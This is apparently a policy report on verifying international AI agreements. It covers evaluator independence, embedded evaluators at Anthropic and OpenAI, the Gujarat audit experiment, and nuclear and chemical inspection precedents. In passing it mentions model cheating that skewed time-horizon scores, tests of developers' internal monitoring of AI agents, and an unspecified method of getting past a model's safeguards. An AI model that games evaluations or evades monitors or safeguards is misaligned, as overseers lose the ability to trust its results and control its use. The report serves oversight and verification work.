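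The value of partial coverage probably depends on how much computing power a violation needs. If an agreement banned only training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would be too slow to pose much of a threat, and inspecting large declared sites would give considerable assurance. If it banned certain kinds of research, or the use of stolen weights, a violator might need only a few chips. Evaluators at the declared companies could then say very little about whether the country as a whole was complying.

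## Who chooses, pays and protects the evaluators

Even if evaluators see enough to judge a declared company, another state has to ask whether they would have written the same report if they owed the company nothing. So far, developers have usually chosen their own evaluators, and an evaluator known for harsh reports may get fewer invitations. If the developer also pays, a harsh report can cost the evaluator income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

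A developer that doesn't pay an evaluator can still end its access, which may hurt as much as losing a fee if the evaluator exists to study unreleased models. Individual evaluators may also have their own reasons to be lenient. Some come from AI companies and own shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work for one.

Evaluators can also lose their impartiality without any money involved. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch every day with the researchers whose monitor she is testing may start giving them the benefit of the doubt. Embedding evaluators in the company makes this more likely, but it also encourages staff to share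 information with them.

### Donations, fees and free computing

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and no money from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with support from the UK's AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though this rule was once looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

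Developers give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. This probably threatens METR's independence less than the developers' control over access does, because METR could use donations to buy tokens but not to place its staff inside Anthropic. It can also afford more than it used to. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

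Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, and it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay one. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any grant or investment outside the contract from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but Apollo could still lose future contracts because of what it reports. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

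Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly because, it says, the work is urgent. In the long term, Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's evaluation fees, but a consultancy of that size might hope to sell Anthropic other services, as Andersen did at Enron. Smaller commercial evaluators are growing quickly. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding.

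Rules about evaluators later taking jobs at the companies they assess are less developed than rules about fees. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest, as it did when a member of its Anthropic team had discussed a job at the company. Apollo's published norms set no cooling-off period before former evaluators may join a company they assessed. Such a period would make hiring harder. Barnes describes recruitment as METR's central constraint and notes that AI companies offer "skyrocketing" pay. An engineer who already gives up a large salary to work at an evaluator might not also accept a two-year ban on joining the companies they assessed.

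### Six people and the bank examiners

The day after Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision works against the company, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow procedures that took decades to develop. Krell expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, but regards it as a pilot.

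If a developer has 3,000 employees and six outside evaluators, its employees work 500 hours for every hour an evaluator works, and the evaluators also have to design tests and write reports. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so sending six people to each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would take about half of them.

Small teams can still learn a great deal if they choose what to look at. A random sample of 300 monitoring logs would probably reveal a fault that affects 1 per cent of them, however many logs the company has. METR's small team at Anthropic also noticed that a public risk report understated the company's acceleration. Krell's objection is much stronger for one-off events. If a manager agreed in a single message to skip a safety test, sampling would almost certainly miss it, and the evaluators would have to rely on a colleague to tell them.

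Small evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. But as evaluators gain deeper access, states will have more reason to attack them, and an organisation of 50 people can't match the security staff of a large AI company.

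### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

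Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the summary in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

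OpenAI rejects this version. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a breach of trust beyond what the letter mentioned, denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They did not explain what the three had done, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

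The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the two accounts may partly describe the same events. An employee could have told METR something he thought it needed for its investigation, and the company could have regarded the same conversation as a leak. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, and the researchers naturally want to defend their reputations.

The uncertainty may matter more to the remaining staff than the details. Three people lost their jobs, at least two of them after contact with outside evaluators, and nobody has publicly explained which conversations were unacceptable. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. That fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account were entirely accurate.

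Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from its work with METR. It doesn't seem to have done so. On 22 October METR published the results of the test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that it ran with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The four assessment agreements followed in November. But Apollo still has to involve OpenAI when someone who isn't on the approved list comes forward, and after the dismissals, few people would probably want to find out how the company reacts.

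### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court there began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to do its audit. On paper the safeguards were strong. The regulator certified auditors and could strike off those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

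Plants could reportedly buy an audit for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about 200 to 300 dollars), while it cost around 40,000 rupees to measure a textile plant's pollution properly. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They placed about half under new rules, chosen at random, and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

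- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

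The researchers also sent teams to repeat readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat visits found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better firms joining the experiment can't explain the improvement. Even under the new rules, though, auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14 per cent there.

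Plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly through cleaner waste water. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

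Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the study did not randomise when that pay began. They also warn that the effect might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The results convinced the regulator to change its own system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator's 2015 guidelines require auditors to be randomly assigned, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee.

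### From factories to AI developers

The behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems, the most relevant result for AI, suggests that an evaluator's character and written principles offer limited protection if its income depends on pleasing the companies it inspects. METR is better placed than auditors under Gujarat's old system because it takes no fee, but it still depends on Anthropic for access and so has some incentive to please the company.

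Back-checks could work even better for some AI tests than for factories. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a second team could repeat an AI test on exactly the same saved checkpoint. If each result has a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an evaluator who falsifies ten results has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>) of having none of them checked.

However, back-checks need a right answer that two honest teams would both find. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed enormously depending on how METR scored cheating. If evaluators earned bonuses for matching a second team on a question like that, they would have a reason to guess the other team's conclusion. Back-checks and accuracy pay are much better suited to dates, chip counts and whether a monitor was switched on.

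Random assignment is harder to copy because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and keep its secrets, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year. A lottery among three evaluators does little to discourage leniency if all three hope to work with the same developer again. The auditors in Gujarat also needed only about a day for each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business, as an evaluator would at an AI company.

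The experiment also depended on a regulator that could shut down a plant. No authority with comparable power seems to back the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an honest report might embarrass a developer without changing the developer's behavior.

### Remedies

Each of the main proposals reduces some of the pressure on evaluators and creates a difficulty of its own.

| Remedy | What it prevents | New difficulty |
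|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Dependence on one developer's fees | Somebody has to control the fund |
| Rotation | Growing loyalty to the host | New evaluators need time to learn how the company works |
| Several evaluators | One team's errors or favours going unnoticed | More outsiders hold the developer's secrets |
| Legal protection for staff | Retaliation against people who speak to evaluators | Staff need to know exactly what they may share |
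| Assignment by a public body | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | The body may favour its own country's developers |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy of 0.05 per cent of what companies invest in general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. Two companies at the top of that range would together contribute more than the $71 million that METR raised. The money would go into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a bad report, so a compulsory levy would be much more convincing.

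Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to move on after a set period. The old rules in Gujarat had such a limit, and auditors still misreported, presumably because they also needed the next plant's business. Rotation therefore does more to stop assessors from getting too close to a company than to remove their financial incentive to please it. Replacing a whole team at once would be wasteful at an AI company. If two of six evaluators left every four months, each would stay for a year, and four people who knew the company would always remain.

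OpenAI already has four outside assessors, but they have different tasks, so a second team rarely looks at the same evidence. To benefit from back-checks, a developer would have to let two evaluators examine some of the same logs or test the same checkpoint before seeing each other's results.

Staff need more specific protection than a general promise not to punish them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. The dispute at OpenAI suggests that a developer could also publish what employees may discuss with evaluators, give written reasons for dismissing anyone who had spoken to them, and let an outside body examine the evidence in confidence. This would protect the company too, because the company could show that an employee had leaked secrets without making them public.

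Several American lawmakers favour government licences for evaluators. Fathom, a policy non-profit, has proposed independent verification organisations that a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes this idea, and California has passed two laws on such organisations and AI auditors, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". But Gujarat's auditors also had government certificates, so a licence is unlikely to be enough if developers can still choose and pay their preferred evaluator.

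Anthropic proposed a stronger rule for US federal law in June 2026. Under the framework described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the largest developers would have six months to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping". The framework would also protect whistleblowers, impose civil penalties for false statements and allow dangerous models to be blocked.

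Anthropic's current arrangements don't meet that standard, because it selected its own evaluators and pays Accenture. The proposal also needs a fair way to produce the ratings. If they were based on developers' opinions, evaluators would have a reason to be lenient. Basing them on repeated tests would reward accuracy instead, at least on questions with clear answers.

For an international agreement, it matters which government assigns the evaluators. An American agency could make METR or Accenture more independent of Anthropic by assigning them, but Chinese officials would still see an American agency sending American evaluators to an American company. They would probably want to help choose the evaluators or send their own inspectors.

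## How inspectors have worked inside rivals' secret facilities

States have let foreign inspectors into nuclear and chemical plants, and even into a factory that made missiles capable of reaching the inspectors' own country. Each time, negotiators agreed in advance where the inspectors could go, how long they could stay and what the host could hide. An agreement that sent Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, or American inspectors into DeepSeek, would need similar rules.

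### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors compare each plant's accounts with their own measurements. Between visits, cameras film the places where material could leave, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's model agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires a state's consent to each inspector and allows the state to object later to one it has accepted. Under the procedure quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the agency proposes an official in writing, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. In September 2023, Iran objected to several of the most experienced inspectors working there, about a third of the core team. The agency protested but could not send them back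 to Iran.

The state can also ask inspectors to examine sensitive design information on its own premises. The documents can stay there as long as inspectors can easily look at them again. An AI developer could let evaluators read its code on the same terms.

Nuclear Policy 101 also cites an agency guideline that sets the false alarm rate at 5 per cent. At that rate, 20 independent tests of an honest state's accounts would produce at least one false alarm about 64 per cent of the time. Inspectors therefore have to ask about a discrepancy before they treat it as a violation.

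According to the IAEA, safeguards concentrated on what states had declared until the early 1990s. Iraq exploited this. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* says that Iraq ran parts of its secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones under inspection, and attributes the failure to detect them mainly to the safeguards system itself. METR's evaluators at OpenAI will be in a similar position when they examine one training run that the company chose.

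The agency's governing board accepted in 1996 that more information, environmental samples and greater physical access would help inspectors find undeclared work, according to an IAEA record of the negotiations. In May 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which states can adopt on top of their existing agreements. The protocol's additions include short-notice access to suspicious sites and visas that let inspectors come and go for at least a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material, which may remain for years, whereas a chip that trained a forbidden model keeps no such trace once someone erases its memory.

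Nuclear inspections are a weaker precedent for the United States and China than for most countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, so they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and keep the International Atomic Energy Agency out of their weapons plants. An AI agreement between them would have to cover the developers each side most wants to protect.

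### Managed access and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers private chemical companies, which worry about trade secrets much as AI developers do. Its managed access rules let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may remove sensitive papers, drape covers over equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

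Several of these measures would ruin an inspection of an AI developer. An evaluator would learn almost nothing from a logged-off computer, whereas a chemist can take a sample from a covered vessel and learn whether it held nerve agent. Random selection would work much better. If the developer supplied a complete list of its training runs, evaluators could pick five at random and examine them closely without learning the secrets of the others.

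Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. The governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after that. They then have 84 hours inside, unless both sides agree on more.

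No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have accused others of violations. An accuser has to name a site, which may expose an informant. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect gains a clean report. The accused may also retaliate with a request of its own. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure that.

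Routine short-notice inspections avoid much of this embarrassment. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, each side could carry out 20 a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, without having to accuse the other of anything. An AI agreement would probably do better with such a quota than with a challenge right that states are afraid to use. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so a host could not gain simply by refusing entry.

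### Thirteen years at the factory gates

The closest precedent for evaluators who stay on site is the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. Satellite images could not reliably show which of the two was inside a canister. From 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gates day and night. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

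Neither group of inspectors could enter the workshops. They could patrol the perimeter and stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. They could measure the cargo and, at Votkinsk, X-ray agreed parts of a missile canister. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened, but the rest of the factory's work stayed secret.

The arrangement survived serious disputes. In March 1990 the Soviet Union moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the two governments had to negotiate a solution. Monitoring under the treaty lasted the full 13 years, until 2001. Americans then stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a treaty on long-range weapons.

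The inspectors had a narrow question to answer, and the host could protect nearly everything unrelated to it. Reciprocity also protected the inspectors, because a government that mistreated them could expect its own people to be mistreated abroad. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI lack this protection because they have no counterparts in China.

The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile. The inspection rights had ended 18 years earlier, and the United States relied on its intelligence agencies for evidence.

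### Information barriers

Inspectors who count nuclear warheads need to know that a container holds a real one, but the radiation from a warhead also reveals details of its design. An information barrier keeps those details secret. A sealed device measures the radiation, compares it with a stored value and lights a green or red lamp. The inspectors see only the lamp. One type of device checks simple attributes, such as whether the container holds more than two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. Another compares the whole pattern of radiation with a template from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

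Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret mass if inspectors can change the mass threshold before each measurement. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so ten answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 8 grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold and limit the number of measurements. Sealed tests of AI models, which apply the same idea to software, would need similar limits.

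Both sides also have to trust the device. The host wants to be sure it doesn't store or transmit the measurement, and the inspectors want to be sure the host hasn't rigged the green lamp. They could build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host would keep the one that had measured a warhead.

Progress has been slow. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Britain and Norway built another together. These projects showed that such devices can work in a laboratory, but no treaty has yet relied on one to verify warheads. Developing an equivalent for AI would also take time, and what it checks would have to stay the same long enough for both sides to examine the device.

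### UNSCOM in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had much wider powers than the inspectors at Votkinsk. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had lost the war and had little choice but to let the inspectors in. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having.

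Because Iraq hid equipment and documents, the commission relied on governments for satellite images, intelligence and staff. Many of the staff remained on their governments' payrolls. The commission also brought in intelligence specialists and listening equipment to intercept Iraqi communications and learn how officials moved banned items before inspectors arrived.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US agencies had used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for their own purposes. Accounts differ on how much the commission's leaders knew. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse to obstruct them, and the reports made the accusation much more believable.

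UNSCOM had already withdrawn its staff in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included security organisations that inspectors had investigated. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years, during which outside governments had far less evidence about its weapons. UNSCOM never returned, and its successor employed inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found none of the stockpiles that their government had described.

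Espionage damaged verification even though UNSCOM's findings were often right. An AI inspector could also collect information useful for an attack, including the locations of data centres, details of their cooling systems and the names of the engineers who keep them running. A developer that suspected this information was going to a foreign military would have good reason to restrict access, and a dishonest developer could claim the same suspicion as an excuse.

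### What an evaluator could carry away

An evaluator with employee-level access to an AI developer could take away several kinds of secret, and they need different protection.

| Secret | Form | Value to a rival | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A large file, about a terabyte | A finished model without the cost of training it | Keep them on the developer's servers and limit outgoing data |
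| Training methods | Anything from one sentence to a large body of code | Faster progress on its own models | Limit what each evaluator reads, which also limits what they can check |
| Compute plans | Dates, chip orders and sites | Advance warning of new models, and targets for sabotage | Give totals, or release details after a delay |
| Security weaknesses | Descriptions of gaps in monitoring or access controls | A way to steal the other secrets | Repair the gaps before anyone else learns of them |

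Model weights are valuable, but the files are large. If a developer limited each evaluator's outgoing data to 10 megabytes a day, sending out a terabyte would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The limit would hardly delay an evaluator stealing a training method that fits in an email, and no limit on data can stop an evaluator from remembering the method.

Evaluators inevitably learn about security weaknesses, because finding them is sometimes their job, as in the tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI that METR lists. If an inspector found a weakness and reported it only to his own government, the inspection would leave the developer worse off.

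An honest evaluator can also lose secrets to thieves. METR (2026) explains how the attacks it disclosed in August happened. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server, using an app largely written by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An intruder got in, asked an agent for the key it used to reach a developer's public models, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR's staff missed the warning signs because they were accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages. The researcher had no access to sensitive material.

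In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. METR had accidentally left a flaw in one of the systems that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. Its database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some output from restricted models. The attackers briefly probed this system, and METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. During its response, METR switched the system off, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher later found and reported it.

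METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. But these attackers seem to have been ordinary criminals, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be more patient and skilled. Such a service might want what METR knows about models' architectures, training processes and release dates. An evaluator that works for several developers is also an unusually attractive target, because one successful attack could reveal every developer's secrets.

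Treaty inspectors are a harder problem, because they may be openly loyal to the rival. Inspectors under the INF Treaty also had protections similar to diplomats', so the host country could expel a suspected spy but not put them on trial.

### The June order on foreign nationals

American law could also keep foreign inspectors away from the models they came to test. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it was worried about a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality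 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order is no longer in force. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June that ended the licence requirement for both models, "including deemed export". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective from 19 November removed an earlier control on model weights and tightened the controls on chips. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no similar order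 against foreign nationals' access to a model.

The government could try again, because the June settlement covered only those two models, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a reprint of an article by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, points out. Mondaq describes the government's legal theory as novel, and one Anthropic customer challenged it in court. But existing rules may already apply to some evaluations. Khawam and Schnabel explain that testing a model for dangerous chemical, biological or cyber abilities could release controlled information to the tester.

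A Chinese inspector testing whether an American model can help build a biological weapon might therefore receive something the law forbids the company to show him. The parties would have to write an exception for inspectors into their laws before the first visit. Khawam and Schnabel recommend vetting foreign employees according to risk instead of excluding them all. That makes sense for employees, because vetting can look for hidden ties to another government, but it would do much less for treaty inspectors, who are openly sent by one.

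### Training methods and warhead designs

A company's training method could be harder to protect during inspections than the design of a nuclear weapon. One reason is that inspectors can count warheads without knowing how they work, so a cover and an information barrier can hide the design. But to check whether a model's training rewarded it for deceiving people, evaluators have to read the training code and the rewards, which are among the things the developer wants to hide.

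A training method is also easier to use than a warhead design. A state that learned how a better warhead works would still need plutonium, specialised factories and perhaps years of work to build one. A rival AI developer already has chips, engineers and a model to improve, so it could try a new method within days. Even a hint can save months of work. If an inspector learns that a developer abandoned an expensive line of research, developers in his own country may decide not to pursue it. A yes-or-no answer about whether a training run used a particular technique could reveal the most valuable fact about that run.

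It is also less clear what needs to be kept secret in AI than in nuclear weapons work. Governments have classified nuclear weapons information for decades, and their staff have detailed rules about what a visitor may see. AI methods change constantly, and the importance of a result may become obvious only months later, so a developer can't easily tell what to hide. If it hides everything that might be important, evaluators will end up with reports as heavily redacted as METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

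A warhead design can stay sensitive for half a century, but a training method may become obsolete or reach competitors through published papers and new hires within a year or two. After a waiting period, inspectors could therefore see some older records in full with less risk. This would help them check past compliance, but it would come too late to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

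### Which rules could work for AI

Inspectors can use most of their procedures for nuclear material and missiles on chips. They can count the chips, seal their enclosures, film the doors and watch the gates of a data centre. A chip that goes missing from a declared site leaves an empty slot, and the host can't copy another chip to replace it, as it could with a file.

Model weights are harder to track than plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within about a month, because a state would need some time to turn it into a weapon. Copying a terabyte of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. The original stays where it was, so counting weights can't detect theft or a hidden copy. Gate monitoring could help only if it covered the network cables and limited how much data could leave, and it would still not reveal how the developer used the model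 inside the facility.

The timetable for challenge inspections would also be too slow for AI companies. A chemical plant can have five days between notice and access. A developer could change a model's instructions in minutes, delete logs in an hour and train a modified version before inspectors arrived. Unannounced visits would shorten the delay, but the developer could still alter the system before inspectors got inside. The developer would have to preserve records continuously, with hashes to expose later changes, so that inspectors could examine the system as it was before they arrived.

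The best parts of the INF precedent are its long stays and reciprocal access. Resident inspectors could notice changes that periodic visitors would miss, and each government's own inspectors would be at risk if it abused the arrangement. But the inspectors at Votkinsk could stay outside the workshops because banned missiles had to come out through the gate. Inspectors who stayed at the gate of an AI company could verify little beyond chips and power. They would have to work inside, where the host's secrets are much harder to separate from the evidence.

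For that reason, information barriers and on-site reading seem most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a registered model passed a fixed test or a run began on the declared date. Domestic evaluators could investigate more open-ended questions about training and monitoring, but the rival state would have to accept their word or find a way to check it. UNSCOM's history is a strong reason to employ any international inspectors directly, forbid them to carry equipment for intelligence agencies, and let those agencies give them leads but not receive the developer's secrets in return.

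Time may be the largest obstacle. Anthropic warned in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that earlier verification regimes took decades to build. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agrees that verification is difficult and adds that Anthropic's analysis never mentioned China. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. A crisis could persuade governments to admit inspectors within months, but it would not give them a tested information barrier for AI or staff who already knew how to inspect a rival's developer without carrying away its secrets.

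## How company access could become a standard among states

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under private contracts that give foreign governments no rights. Before states could rely on such access, they would have to agree whose evaluators can work inside which developers, who reads the full reports, and what happens when a developer refuses. A rival state will trust evidence most if its own people have seen it, but developers most want to keep their secrets from those same people.

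### Four ways to organise the evaluators

Two states could agree to mutual recognition, in which each appoints evaluators for its own developers and accepts the other's findings. The United States and the European Union do this with inspections of drug factories, though they assessed each other's inspectorates before relying on them. For AI, the state where a developer works would license the evaluators, and only that state's government would read the full report, so few secrets would leave the country. But the other state would receive a verdict from evaluators whose government might prefer them to find nothing, so mutual recognition suits allies better than rivals.

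A joint team would have members from both rivals, and perhaps from other countries, who examine the same evidence at the same developer. Because a Chinese member who disagreed with the American members could write a dissent, a unanimous report would be more convincing than one from a single country's team. But if the team could report only what everyone agreed on, the host country could block any unwelcome finding through its own members. The developer would also have to admit someone who works for a rival state.

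With reciprocal stationing, each rival sends its own inspectors to the other's developers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at each other's missile factories. Each government would believe its own staff, but a developer's secrets would be more exposed than under any other design. The two sides would also have to agree whether "reciprocal" means equal numbers of inspectors per developer or per state. If one state had five covered developers and the other had three, placing six inspectors at each developer would put 30 in the first state and 18 in the second. If each state admitted 18 instead, developers in the first state would have an average of fewer than four inspectors each.

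An international inspectorate would employ its own staff, as the IAEA does. Each rival state would probably trust these inspectors less than its own, but states without frontier developers could rely on them too. A developer would have less reason to fear that an inspector reported to a competitor's government, but the inspectorate's archive would hold every developer's secrets in one place.

The table lists terms that would fit each design. Rival states have not tried any of them at AI developers, so the last two rows are judgements.

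| | National evaluators with mutual recognition | Joint team | Reciprocal stationing | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The host state | Both states nominate members; the host can refuse individuals | Each state appoints its own; the host can refuse individuals | The inspectorate's director |
| Who reads the full report | The host government | All team members, on the host's premises | The government that sent the inspectors | The inspectorate; governments receive its verdict |
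| Who settles disputes | The two governments, by negotiation | A panel with a neutral chair | A standing commission of both states | A technical panel, then a governing council |
| What follows a refusal | The host penalises the developer; the other state can withdraw recognition | The team reports the refusal to both governments | The other state can withdraw the same access | The council can declare a breach, and members decide on sanctions |
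| Confidence for a rival | Low | Moderate to high | High, at the sites its inspectors can enter | Moderate at first |
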